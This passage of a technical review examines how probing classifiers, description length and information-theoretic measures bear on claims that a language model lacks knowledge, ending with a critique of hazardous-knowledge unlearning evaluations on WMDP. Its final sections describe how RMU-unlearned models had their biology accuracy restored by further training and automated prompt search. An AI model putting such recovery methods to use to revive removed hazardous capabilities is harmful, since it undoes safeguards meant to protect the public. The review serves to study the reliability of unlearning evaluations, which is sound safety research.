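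On layer 0, accuracy is higher on the random tags than on the real ones. The word vector for "run" is the same whether the word is a verb or a noun, so the probe cannot always get the real tag right, whereas the random tag depends only on the word. Codelength still distinguishes the two tasks, because the probe has to learn much more to predict the random tags. The random tags also needed a larger probe. On layer 1, training with the variational code pruned the two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

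Voita and Titov conclude that ELMo's representations have a clear structure with respect to real tags and none with respect to random ones. But part of the gap in codelength comes from the labels. In the control task, each word type has an independent tag, and Alice has to convey each word type's tag at least once. With 40,000 word types and four bits per tag, for example, this would take 160 kilobits, however good the representations were. We should therefore expect a long control codelength from any network.

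Comparing representations on the same labels avoids this problem. The real tags took 173 kilobits to encode from the word vectors and 96 from the first layer, so the first layer makes them much easier to learn. In a second set of experiments, on seven language tasks, Voita and Titov compared a trained ELMo with a copy with random weights above the word vectors. For part-of-speech tags, accuracy on the first layer was 97.8% with the trained network and 95.7% with the random one, while the online codelengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. For labelling phrases, the codelengths were 570 and 1,081 kilobits.

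### Stability across probes and random seeds

One argument for description length is that it depends less than accuracy does on researchers' arbitrary choices. Voita and Titov repeated the control-task experiment with ten probes that had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. On layer 0, eight of the probes were more accurate on the random tags and two were more accurate on the real tags, but the codelength was longer for the random tags with all ten.

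On layer 1, the online codelength of the real tags stayed between 87 and 96 kilobits across probes, while that of the random tags ranged from 477 to 790 kilobits, mostly because smaller probes are worse at memorising. The random tags always took more bits, but a ratio such as "five times as many" holds only for a particular probe.

The random seed, which sets a probe's initial weights, affected codelength less than it affected accuracy. With one seed, accuracy was higher on layer 1 (97.48%) than on layer 2 (97.31%), but with another it was higher on layer 2 (97.48%) than on layer 1 (97.38%). The codelengths of the two layers stayed well apart across five seeds.

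The variational and online codes usually gave the same ranking, although they account for the probe in different ways. Coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, was an exception. On the second layer, the variational code was shorter for the random network than for the trained one (54.3 against 56.8 kilobits), while the online code was shorter for the trained network (55 against 65 kilobits).

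### Recent uses

Researchers have since applied the method beyond grammar. Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, studied a small version of Chronos-Bolt, Amazon's model for forecasting time series. They gave it pure sine waves between 2 and 250 Hz and trained linear probes to tell which of two frequency bands a wave belonged to. They report that, compared with the uniform code, the probes saved close to 100% of the bits in the four main blocks of the model's decoder and a smaller share at the output layer, especially for tasks that split the low frequencies.

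Pagani and colleagues tried 100 probe settings and kept the one with the shortest code. Choosing the best of 100 test accuracies would inflate the result, but codelength can account for the choice, because Alice needs fewer than seven bits to tell Bob which setting to use.

Their control is less informative. When they replaced the labels with random ones, the codelength matched or exceeded that of the uniform code, and they take this as confirmation that the probe is selective. But if every example received its own random label, as their description suggests, no probe could have shortened the code, however much it could memorise. Where the codelength exceeded that of the uniform code, it did so because the probe made confident predictions about random labels.

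Other studies have measured codelengths after attempts to make a model ignore a property, which is closer to the problem of unlearning. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Such models often take a shortcut and answer "yes" when the second sentence only repeats words from the first. One of several training methods that discourage this raised accuracy from 38.9% to 74.0% on test cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The model had come to rely less on the overlap between the sentences, but a linear probe could detect that overlap more easily than before, and the compression ratio rose from 3.2 to 4.9.

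Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, probed BERT and similar models for the gender of the person in a short biography. In the final layer of BERT-large, the compression ratio was 23.08. It fell to 11.98 when the model's original training used text with the gendered words altered, and only to 20.34 when developers applied the same method to the finished model. (The paper's formula has the ratio upside down, but its figures make sense only as uniform length divided by codelength.)

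With two possible labels, the uniform code uses 1 bit per label, so compression ratios of 23.08 and 11.98 correspond to about 0.043 and 0.083 bits per label. The probe therefore saved 96% of the bits before the more effective treatment and 92% after it, even though the ratio fell by about half. At high values, the compression ratio exaggerates differences that look small as a share of bits saved.

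### Sample size, blocks and training procedure

In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) criticise description length because it depends on how many labels researchers have. They repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with samples of different sizes. With 461 labels, the word vectors had the shortest code, about 12% shorter than the first layer's. With 474,838 labels, their code was 76% longer than the first layer's.

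Such reversals occur because a representation that is easy to learn from at first may be worse in the long run. In the invented example, suppose instead that after the first 1,000 labels, probe A stays at 0.6 bits per label while probe B falls to 0.3. If Alice has another 9,000 labels to send, B now has the shorter code, with a total of 4,020 bits compared with 6,310 for A.

Dividing by the uniform length does not solve this. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses the compression ratio to compare languages with datasets of different sizes. The ratio corrects for the fact that more labels take more bits, but it still depends on dataset size, because the early blocks, in which the probe has learned little, make up a smaller part of a larger dataset. In the example, the ratio rises from 2.2 to 3.2 for probe A and from 1.5 to 5.0 for probe B as the dataset grows.

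The online codelength also depends on where the blocks end. If Alice used only two blocks, ending at labels 100 and 1,000, she would have to send the last 900 labels using probe A trained on just 100. At 1.5 bits per label, the total would be 1,550 bits instead of 910, with the same probe and data. Whitney and colleagues note that the order of the examples matters too, particularly in small datasets. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026) deals with this by using the same block order for all the architectures it compares within a run.

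Better training can also shorten the code. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, replaced training in blocks with continuous training that keeps revisiting earlier examples. Combined with an adjustment to the networks' confidence, this gave much shorter codes for several image datasets than earlier work had reported. The images and labels had not changed, so the earlier codelengths depended partly on how the networks were trained.

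Whitney and colleagues propose surplus description length as a remedy for the dependence on sample size. Researchers first choose a tolerance ε, the cost per label at which they would regard the task as solved. They then add up only the cost above it:

surplus = Σᵢ max(0, L(i) − ε),

where L(i) is the expected cost of a new label after training on i examples. Once the probe reaches the tolerance, further labels add nothing. With ε = 0.6 bits in the original example, the surplus is 310 bits for probe A. Probe B has accumulated 720 bits and is still above the tolerance when the labels run out, so its surplus is at least 720. On ELMo with 461 labels, the method gave only such lower bounds for all three layers, which correctly signals that the sample was too small to judge them. The surplus still depends on the probe and its training procedure.

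### What a long codelength shows

A codelength is the length of one particular message, and a better probe might produce a shorter one. A short code therefore shows that the labels are easy to extract from the representations, although, like high accuracy, it may result from the wording of the inputs. A long code shows only that the labels were hard to extract with the probe, training procedure and number of examples the researchers used.

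An example that Whitney and colleagues use for another purpose shows the difference. Each representation is a string of d random bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of the bits at certain secret positions are 1. Someone who knows the form of the rule can recover the secret positions with simple algebra from slightly more than d examples. With far fewer examples, no method does better than guessing. If d is 4,096 and a researcher has 600 labelled examples, the online code will save almost nothing, even though the representations completely determine the labels.

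A real network can also make information harder to extract without removing it. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar found that the compression of gender information fell through the early and middle layers of their models, at one point to notably below its level in a network with random weights. It then rose again and was highest in the final layer. They describe the models as first suppressing gender and later reintroducing it. But each layer computes its output from the layer before, so whatever the final layer contained about the biography must have passed through the layer with the lowest compression. That information was there either in a form that was difficult for the probe to extract or in the vectors of words that the probe did not receive.

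Changing the probe can reverse the conclusion about whether unlearning worked in a language model. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) used a probe that generates text to recover information that linear probes had suggested was forgotten.

Tests of hazardous knowledge are usually small, which adds to the difficulty. Voita and Titov put 0.1% of their labels in the first block, which would be less than one question on a 600-question test. A researcher has to use larger blocks and so send more of the labels before the probe has learned much. A linear probe with thousands of weights can also fit a few hundred questions perfectly and then be overconfident on the next block. This can make the code longer than a uniform code even if the representations contain some of the answers.

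A good probe would also save few bits if the model contained only a little of the knowledge. The uniform code for 600 four-option questions takes 1,200 bits. If a model contains 24 of the answers, even a probe that identified all 24 with certainty and lost nothing on the rest would save only 48 bits, or 4%. Learning to recognise those answers could easily take more than 48 bits, and the codelength would then be no shorter than for a model that contained none of them.

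## What information theory says about probes

Accuracy, selectivity and codelength all depend on the choice of probe, but the mutual information between a representation and a label, a measure from information theory, does not. If researchers could estimate it, they might define missing knowledge as zero mutual information and use the probe only as a measuring instrument. Computational linguists debated this idea in 2020 and 2021 in their work on grammar, but their arguments also apply to claims that a model lacks knowledge.

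### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a label T is the average number of bits that the best possible code spends on it:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t),

where p(t) is the probability of the label t. Four equally common answers have an entropy of 2 bits, and a label that never varies has an entropy of zero. The conditional entropy H(T | R) is the average number of bits that a sender still has to spend when the receiver already has the representation R. Mutual information is the difference:

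I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

A representation that only rules out one of four options, as in the earlier example, provides 0.42 bits of mutual information.

The receiver in these definitions can do any amount of computation and knows from the start the true probability of every label given every representation, whereas Bob had to learn from the labels he had already received.

### The argument for the most accurate probe

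Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proposed that the purpose of probing is to estimate I(T; R). A probe's average cost per label, its cross-entropy, is

cross-entropy = H(T | R) + KL,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. It is the average number of extra bits that the probe spends because its probabilities are wrong, and it is never negative. H(T) minus the cross-entropy is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. It follows that researchers should always use the probe that performs best on held-out data, however complex it is.

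This contradicts the usual advice to keep probes simple. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a representation encodes a property or the probe has merely learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because a probe can learn the task only from a representation that contains the necessary information. They also object to penalising probes for memorising, because memorising words is a large part of knowing a language. The flexible probes that mislabelled names like "Systems" were more accurate overall, and Pimentel and colleagues think the remedy for those errors is a better probe.

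Their second result undermines the whole enterprise. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, states that no computation on a variable can increase its mutual information with another. A network computes its representation R from a sentence S, so anyone who has S can compute R, and R cannot reduce their uncertainty about the label by more than S already does:

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).

If the network also gives every sentence a different representation, someone with unlimited resources can recover S from R. The inequality then holds in both directions, so the two quantities are equal. The representation contains exactly as much information about grammar as the plain text, even if the network's weights are random. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that looking for syntax in representations is nonsensical under this definition. They concede that many researchers care about how easily a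 probe can extract the information, and they urge others to define ease of extraction rigorously, but do not do so themselves.

### Control functions and the gain

As a replacement for control tasks, Pimentel and colleagues introduced control functions. A control function c removes part of the representation, and the gain is the information lost as a result:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)).

The control functions remove a word's context by replacing the word's representation in BERT, a language model from 2018, with a vector that depends only on the word type. One version uses a vector from fastText, a set of word vectors learned from large amounts of text. The other, called one-hot, gives each word type a random vector that is then trained along with the probe.

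The experiments covered part-of-speech tags and dependency labels (such as "subject" or "object") in 11 languages. For each estimate, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 MLP probes with different settings, chose the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data, and measured its cross-entropy on test data. The table gives results for three of the languages, in bits per label.

| Task and language | Entropy of the labels | Left with BERT | Left with fastText | Gain over fastText | Left with one-hot |
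|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Part of speech, Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 1.15 |
| Part of speech, Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.88 |
| Dependency label, English | 4.48 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.35 |
| Dependency label, Korean | 4.17 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 1.50 |
| Dependency label, Turkish | 3.95 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.05 | 2.01 |

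For part-of-speech tags, BERT improved on fastText in only five of the 11 languages. For dependency labels it did so in all of them, by between 1.2% and 12.2% of the labels' entropy. (The paper describes the largest gain as 12% more information than the control, but compared with the 3.48 bits that fastText provided in English, it is about 16% more.)

A negative gain is impossible in theory, because c(R) can be computed from R, so the Turkish result must be an estimation error. If BERT's vectors identify the word, they contain all the information in the fastText vectors, so the probe on BERT missed at least 0.13 of the 0.36 bits it left unexplained, leaving sampling error aside. This is a rare case in which a probe's partial false negative can be proved from theory, and the probe was the best of 50 trained on nearly 38,000 words.

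FastText and one-hot vectors both identify only the word, so they have the same mutual information with the tag. Yet in Turkish, the probe was left with 0.23 bits of uncertainty about the tag when it used fastText vectors and 0.88 bits when it used one-hot vectors. Through training, fastText vectors come to reflect which words behave alike, and this helps a probe with words it has not seen before. Mutual information does not count this advantage, although most people would call what the vectors reflect knowledge.

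With perfect probes, the true gain would equal the information that a sentence adds about a word's tag once the word is known. This amount would be the same for any network that preserves all the information in the sentence, so even the true gain is a property of the language.

### How control tasks and control functions relate

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang's question by rewriting the cross-entropy as

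cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL.

Hewitt and Liang distinguished two reasons a probe may have a low cross-entropy: the representation is informative (a high I), or the probe has learned the task well (a low KL). But learning the task well can only bring the cross-entropy down to H(T | R), so no probe can do better than the representation allows. The distinction helps to explain why one probe beats another, but does not show that a probe can supply missing information.

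Zhu and Rudzicz then compared the two kinds of control. To do so, they measured selectivity in cross-entropy instead of accuracy, as the loss on the control task minus the loss on the real one. As an estimate of information, it has the error

KL(real task) − KL(control task) + constant,

while the error of the gain is

KL(full representation) − KL(reduced representation).

Both errors are small if the probe falls equally far short of the ideal in the two conditions, but nobody can compute either error. Zhu and Rudzicz conclude that the two criteria are equivalent when the randomisation is perfect.

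Their derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation. This holds when researchers shuffle labels example by example, but in Hewitt and Liang's design the random tag depends on the word, which the representation identifies. This dependence adds a term to the formula, which still holds because the term does not depend on the probe. However, the equivalence fails because the control task's KL then measures how badly the probe memorises, and the gain has no corresponding term.

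The experiments do not show much agreement between selectivity and gain either. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes on a multilingual BERT with more than 10,000 settings and ranked them by each criterion. The rank correlations were 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. They call this high agreement because the correlations between accuracy-based and entropy-based versions of the same criterion were just as low, between 0.06 and 0.18. A more natural reading is that all these rankings are largely unrelated. Some broad rules did hold under both criteria, such as using a little weight decay and preferring small probes with one hidden layer to purely linear ones.

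A claim that knowledge is absent depends most on the KL divergence on the real task, which is the information the probe missed. Subtracting a control cancels this term only if the probe missed the same amount in the control condition.

### Information for a limited observer

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, drew the opposite conclusion from the data-processing inequality. They argued that probing would be pointless if it measured mutual information, so it must measure something else. They imagined a representation that assigns each sentence a unique whole number. This representation has the same mutual information with any property as BERT's does, but it is useless in practice.

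The measure they used instead comes from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. An encrypted message has high mutual information with the sender's plans, because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. To a reader who cannot break the code, it reveals nothing. Xu and colleagues therefore restrict the observer to a family V of prediction rules, for instance all linear probes, and define

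H_V(T | R) = the lowest average cost per label that any rule in V achieves given R,

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R),

where H_V(T) is the lowest cost without R. If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, computation can increase usable information, as decryption does. This doesn't conflict with the data-processing inequality, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, because processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable.

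Hewitt and colleagues also improved the comparison with a baseline. Subtracting a baseline's score penalises a representation for lacking information that the baseline contains. In conditional probing, one probe receives both the baseline and the representation, another receives only the baseline, and the difference between their scores measures what the representation adds. They applied this to the comparison of ELMo's layers that Hewitt and Liang had left open. By subtraction, the first layer provided 0.20 bits about parts of speech beyond the initial word vectors, and the second provided 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the gap between the layers came from information that the word vectors already contained.

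The definition of usable information assumes that the observer has found the best rule in the family, which in practice takes labelled examples. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that shrinks with more examples and grows with the complexity of the family. The bound is weak for small tests. With 600 four-option questions and a probe that never gives an option a probability below 1/16, one of the bound's two terms alone is 0.89 bits at 95% confidence, out of a possible 2 bits. The actual error is usually much smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

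*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) defines information in a way that depends on the number of labelled examples. An observer starts with prior beliefs, updates them on N labelled examples, and then predicts new labels with and without the representation. Bayesian mutual information is the difference between the average losses of these two sets of predictions, weighted by how often each label actually occurs. With the priors used in the paper's experiments, it is zero when N is zero. As N grows, it approaches ordinary mutual information if the observer's beliefs allow for the true distribution, and usable information otherwise.

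The information an observer gains from a representation can be negative if the representation misleads the observer. Suppose two variables are unrelated and each has four equally likely values, but the observer believes they tend to match and assigns a match a probability of 2/5 instead of 1/4. If the observer uses the second variable to predict the first, the average log loss is 2.07 bits, compared with 2 bits if the observer ignores it.

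Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes on up to 50 different amounts of data in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. They approximated the Bayesian observer with a single set of probe weights. With very few labels, BERT and similar models often gave negative information about dependency labels, because the probes overfitted the models' long vectors. With plenty of labeled English data, ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, was the most informative. As the data grew, random word vectors slowly caught up with fastText, as expected if the two contain the same information and differ only in how quickly a probe can learn to use it.

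Description length sums the observer's prediction loss over the whole learning curve, whereas Bayesian mutual information compares losses at one point on it. More recently, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposed judging training data by how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from it. The paper's simplest estimate of this amount is the area between the learning curve and its final level, which is the same calculation that gave probe A 410 bits in the earlier example.

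### Why mutual information cannot define missing knowledge

Suppose Q is the text of a multiple-choice question and A is its correct answer. Each question has one correct answer, so the text fixes it and H(A | Q) = 0. This does not mean that a reader could work out the answer. It means only that a complete answer key exists, and the observer in Shannon's definitions has that key. If the representation R is lossless, the observer can recover the question from R and look up the answer, so H(A | R) = 0 as well and

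I(A; R) = H(A).

With four equally common answers, the mutual information is 2 bits for a model trained on virology, a model trained on no text about viruses, and a network with random weights. The model's knowledge does not affect the result because the observer does not need it.

Control functions do not help distinguish a model that has the knowledge from one that lacks it. If the control function keeps the question intact, the gain is zero for every lossless model. If it removes the answer options, the gain may be positive, but it is the same for both models.

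Shannon's theory can describe knowledge when the fact is random. If a researcher puts a random ten-digit number in a model's training data, a model that memorises it can provide about 33 bits of information about it, and a model trained without it can provide none. The facts of virology, however, are the same for every model, so researchers can vary only whether a model was trained on them, which is the idea behind never-exposed models.

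Limiting the probe isn't enough by itself. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096-entry activation vectors can normally fit all 3,668 WMDP questions, whatever their answers, as with the XSTest prompts. If the benchmark is the whole population of questions, the best linear rule therefore gets every answer right, and usable information is at its maximum whether or not the model learned any biology.

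The number of labels has to be limited too. Suppose an informed model has computed the answer to each question and represents it as one of four directions. A linear probe may learn to recognise these directions from 100 labelled questions and then predict the answers to the rest. If a model represents only the wording, the same probe may memorise the 100 answers, but it can only guess the others. This difference would disappear if every question were labelled.

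This suggests a partial answer to the dispute over whether probes should be simple or accurate. Pimentel and colleagues are right that a weak probe is a poor choice for showing that knowledge is absent, because it can fail even when the knowledge is there. But a powerful probe with unlimited labels would find the answers in any model. Researchers need a probe that is good at extracting what the model has computed, trained on too few labels to learn the subject itself. Any resulting claim of absence depends on the choice of probe and the number of labels.

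In practice, estimates of mutual information already depend on such limits, even when researchers do not present them that way. *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning* (2024) proposes measuring how much mutual information an unlearned model's intermediate layers retain about the labels of the data it should have forgotten. The method trains a network that reuses the model's later layers and computes a lower bound, so the result describes what that network could extract. The exact mutual information would be useless here, because lossless layers would have the same value before and after unlearning.

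### Representations that lose information

The argument assumes that representations are lossless. Pimentel and colleagues justified this by noting that two continuous vectors are extremely unlikely to be identical. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) have since proved it for the decoder-only transformers behind most current language models, in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. The last token's representation varies smoothly with the model's weights, so two different prompts can have the same representation only if the weights lie in a set with zero volume. Random initialisation avoids this set with probability one, and ordinary training does not move the weights into it.

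They also compared the representations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in each of six models and found no two alike. Their algorithm reconstructed 20-token prompts exactly from the vectors at one layer of GPT-2 Small. They infer that "if probes or inversion methods fail, it is not because the information is missing". This is correct for information about the prompt, but it doesn't show that the model has learned the answer to a question in the prompt, since the theorem also covers untrained models.

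Real computers round numbers, however, so prompts with very similar representations can become indistinguishable. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, showed that two sequences that differ only by one more repetition of the last token can have almost identical final representations. In Gemma 7B, the difference was near the limit of the machine's precision after about 50 repeated digits. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, found no collisions in Llama and Qwen models at full precision or after rounding the activations to 8 bits, but found a small number after rounding to 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none when they reduced the precision of the weights instead, which still allows the activations to differ.

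Rare words may be a more relevant case, because questions about hazardous biology and chemistry are full of rare names and numbers. *TIDE* (2026) compared a billion-parameter model's representations of pairs of sentences that differed in a single token. When that token was rare, the two representations stayed close together until the last few layers, and when it was a number, they were close even in those layers.

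Such losses usually reduce mutual information only slightly. Suppose rounding merges ten pairs of questions in a 600-question test, and the two questions in each pair have different answers. The observer is then unsure between two answers on 20 questions. That is one bit of uncertainty on each of the 20, or about 0.03 bits per question averaged over the test, so the mutual information falls from 2 bits to 1.97. A model could lose these 0.03 bits whether it knows the other 580 answers or knows nothing.

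If two questions with different answers have exactly the same final representation, the model must respond to both in the same way, so it gets at least one of them wrong. Such a collision proves ignorance, but only for those two questions in that wording. Distinct representations are not evidence that the model knows either answer.

An unlearning method could send every question about viruses to the same vector at one layer, at every token. The mutual information between that layer's activations and the answers would then be zero, and by the data-processing inequality the later layers could not recover the answers. But the facts might remain in the weights of the earlier layers, and a differently worded question might retrieve them, so zero mutual information would not show that the developer had removed them.

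## Probing models said to have lost hazardous knowledge

The best-known attempt to use a probe to show that a model had lost hazardous knowledge tested an unlearning method much like the hypothetical one that maps every question about viruses to the same vector.

### Two tests that found almost nothing

Li and colleagues released WMDP together with an unlearning method called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). RMU trains a model on hazardous and ordinary text at the same time. On hazardous text it pushes the activations at one chosen layer towards a fixed random vector, and on ordinary text it holds them close to those of the original model. Training minimises

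loss = average of ‖h − c·u‖² over hazardous text + α · average of ‖h − h₀‖² over ordinary text,

where h is the changed model's activation vector at the chosen layer, h₀ is the original model's, u is a random vector of length one, and c and α are constants that the developer sets. Training adjusts only the chosen layer and the two before it, so every other layer keeps its original weights.

The accuracy of the models' own answers fell close to chance in biology and cybersecurity. Their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, fell by only one or two points.

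| Model | Biology before (%) | Biology after (%) | Cybersecurity before (%) | Cybersecurity after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 | 31.2 | 44.0 | 28.2 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 | 30.7 | 49.7 | 29.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 | 34.0 | 52.0 | 30.8 |

To show that RMU did more than hide the knowledge, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe at every layer to predict which of the letters A to D was correct. They trained it on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. They published the scores only as a graph and describe them as slightly better than random for both subjects and both model sizes.

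*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar result for a very different method. A separate classifier screens each prompt, and if the prompt looks hazardous, the method adds noise to the token vectors before they enter the model. Zephyr's accuracy on the biology questions fell from 64.2% to 24.7%. Linear probes trained on three models' output scores instead of their hidden layers also performed at chance (again, the probes' accuracy appears only in a graph).

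The knowledge was still there in this case, because the method never changes the model. When the classifier's training data included only two chemistry questions, it missed about 27% of the hazardous test questions, and those reached the original model unaltered. Liu and colleagues want the outputs to resemble those of a model without the knowledge, for users who have no access to the weights, and do not claim to have erased anything. Their result shows that a probe can score at chance on a model that still has the knowledge.

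RMU does change the weights, so it was less clear at first whether it had removed the knowledge. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) later raised an RMU model's accuracy on the biology questions from 29.9% to about the original 64.4%, although the answers could barely be read from its activations before.

### Why the probes missed the knowledge

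A probe's failure on an unlearned model is not convincing evidence that the knowledge is gone, even if the same probe succeeded on the original model, because unlearning may have changed the form in which the knowledge is stored. Łucki and colleagues compared the two models with the logit lens, a technique that applies a model's own output step to the activations of an earlier layer, and used the resulting scores for A, B, C and D to choose an answer. At the best layer of the original model, the technique was 66.2% accurate, slightly better than the model itself. At the best layer of the RMU model, its accuracy was only 31.8%, even though most of the knowledge was recoverable.

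Using the letter of the right answer as the label made the probe more likely to fail. Before that letter can appear in a model's activations, the model has to recall the relevant fact, compare it with four options and identify the match. In the original Zephyr, the logit lens could decode the answers at layer 19 of 32. RMU disturbs the activations in an earlier layer. A probe placed before the disturbance would probably read activations from which the model had not yet computed the letter, and a probe placed after it would read activations that later layers could no longer process. Neither probe would reveal much about the facts stored in the weights.

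RMU also seems to be triggered by a text's subject more than by particular facts. Li and colleagues' first version of the method lowered Zephyr's accuracy on MMLU's virology questions from 52.4% to 22.9% but hardly changed its accuracy on college biology (65.3% to 64.6%). A method that disrupts whatever looks like virology will make a virology probe fail even if it removes no specific knowledge.

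### The argument that unlearning evaluations are inconclusive

A test that seems to recover knowledge from a model may have taught the model some of it. For this reason, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that evaluations can understate the success of unlearning as well as overstate it.

One of their experiments used TOFU, a dataset about 200 invented authors, and Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU was created. They trained Phi-1.5 on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about some of the authors and tested it on questions about others. Its accuracy rose significantly, although it could not have known anything about the authors in the test questions. The questions must therefore share patterns that help a model guess. A probe trained on half of WMDP could benefit from similar patterns, so its success might not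 reflect hazardous knowledge in the model, but these patterns would not explain why a probe failed.

Feng and colleagues also estimate how much information a recovery test could itself supply. Łucki and colleagues had reached nearly 55% accuracy on about 1,300 biology questions with a 100-token prompt found by automated search. At two bits per correct answer, that is about 1,430 bits, and such a prompt can hold about 1,500. If we count only the improvement over guessing, 55% accuracy requires about 380 bits. The prompt could therefore have held an answer key. However, the search used fewer than ten WMDP questions, whose answers contain less than 20 bits, so most of the key would have had to come from elsewhere, such as the original model, which the search also used.

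In the best recoveries, accuracy returned to almost exactly the level of the original model. That would be a strange coincidence if the tests had taught the model the facts, so they probably did not.

A more serious problem is that the results depend on how the model gives its answer. Using the same kind of prompt, Feng and colleagues measured 53.9% accuracy when they compared the probabilities of the four letters and 26.3% when they checked what the model wrote. A model may therefore recover its ability to choose among options without becoming much more useful to someone who asks an open question. The reverse is possible too, and a probe for letters would not detect it. Feng and colleagues also recommend testing for memorised text, because a positive result is strong evidence that the information is present, "even if a negative result remains inconclusive".

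### What two evaluations from 2026 measure

More recent work looks at aspects of a model that earlier tests ignored. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measure how unlearning changes a model's sensitivity to its weights. For each weight θᵢ they compute

Fᵢ = average over texts x of (∂L(x)/∂θᵢ)²,

where L(x) is the model's prediction loss on a text. Fᵢ is large if a small change in the weight would strongly affect the loss. The reported shift is the length of the difference between the vectors F before and after unlearning, as a percentage of the length before. They calculate it separately for hazardous text, related text that the model should still understand, and general text. A second measure does the same for the curvature of the loss.

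Ataee and Triantafillou applied RMU to Llama-3.1-8B and measured a shift of 7.05% on hazardous text, 6.04% on related text and 0.24% on general text. The update was concentrated on the broad subject area, but affected hazardous text only slightly more than related text. They state that such a shift does not prove the knowledge was removed, since the model may have suppressed or rerouted it. Across 11 unlearned versions of the model, larger shifts on hazardous text were associated with larger recoveries after further training (a rank correlation of 0.65), probably partly because three of the models had barely changed and so had little to recover.

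TRIAGE compares each unlearned model with its original, so it can show how much the model has changed. However, it does not include measurements from a model that never learned the material.

Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) do use exposure to training data as a baseline in *LUMOS*, but for general facts rather than hazardous ones. They studied OLMo 2, a family of models with fully public training data. Some questions came from text in that data, and others concerned events after March 25, 2025, which the models could not have seen. Without worked examples in the prompt, linear probes scored between 71 and 83 on the seen facts and between 51 and 64 on the unseen ones.

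The same models were tested on different questions in the seen and unseen sets, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the questions. Ye and colleagues also made the unseen set harder by discarding every question that any of three models had answered correctly at least once in 11 attempts. They acknowledge this selection bias and report results for the unfiltered set separately. A model trained in the same way but without the seen facts would allow a cleaner comparison, because both models could be tested on the same questions.

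On questions about current events, which none of the models had learned about, the probe scored 64 with the smallest model, 60 with the middle one and 51 with the largest. These differences must have come from something other than knowledge of the events. A researcher who expected the same score from every model without the knowledge would have misread at least one of them.

### How precise a test with 636 questions can be

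WMDP now has 1,273 biology questions, so the half that Li and colleagues held out contains about 636. If a probe guesses at random, its score has a standard error of

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 636) = 0.017,

or 1.7 percentage points, and 95% of such scores fall between about 21.6% and 28.4%. The 1,987 cybersecurity questions leave about 993 for testing, which reduces the standard error to 1.4 points.

Suppose that a model knows a share k of the answers, that the probe can read a share s of what the model knows, and that it guesses the rest. Its expected accuracy is then

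25% + 75% × k × s.

A probe that scores 27% on 636 questions could have a true accuracy as high as 30.5%, which corresponds to k × s of about 7%. The model may then still retain about 93 of the 1,273 answers if the probe reads all of its knowledge, or about 185 if the probe reads only half. Researchers can calculate the sampling error but not s, which was close to zero in the tests described above.

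A larger test would reduce only the sampling error. Researchers would need about 1,320 test questions, more than the whole biology set contains, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a probe with a true accuracy of 28% from chance, with a 5% false alarm rate.

Testing every layer makes "slightly better than random" harder to interpret. If the probes at Zephyr's 32 layers gave random, independent answers, the best one would score 28.6% on average. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring layers have similar activations, but the best layer can still look better than chance when there is no knowledge to find.

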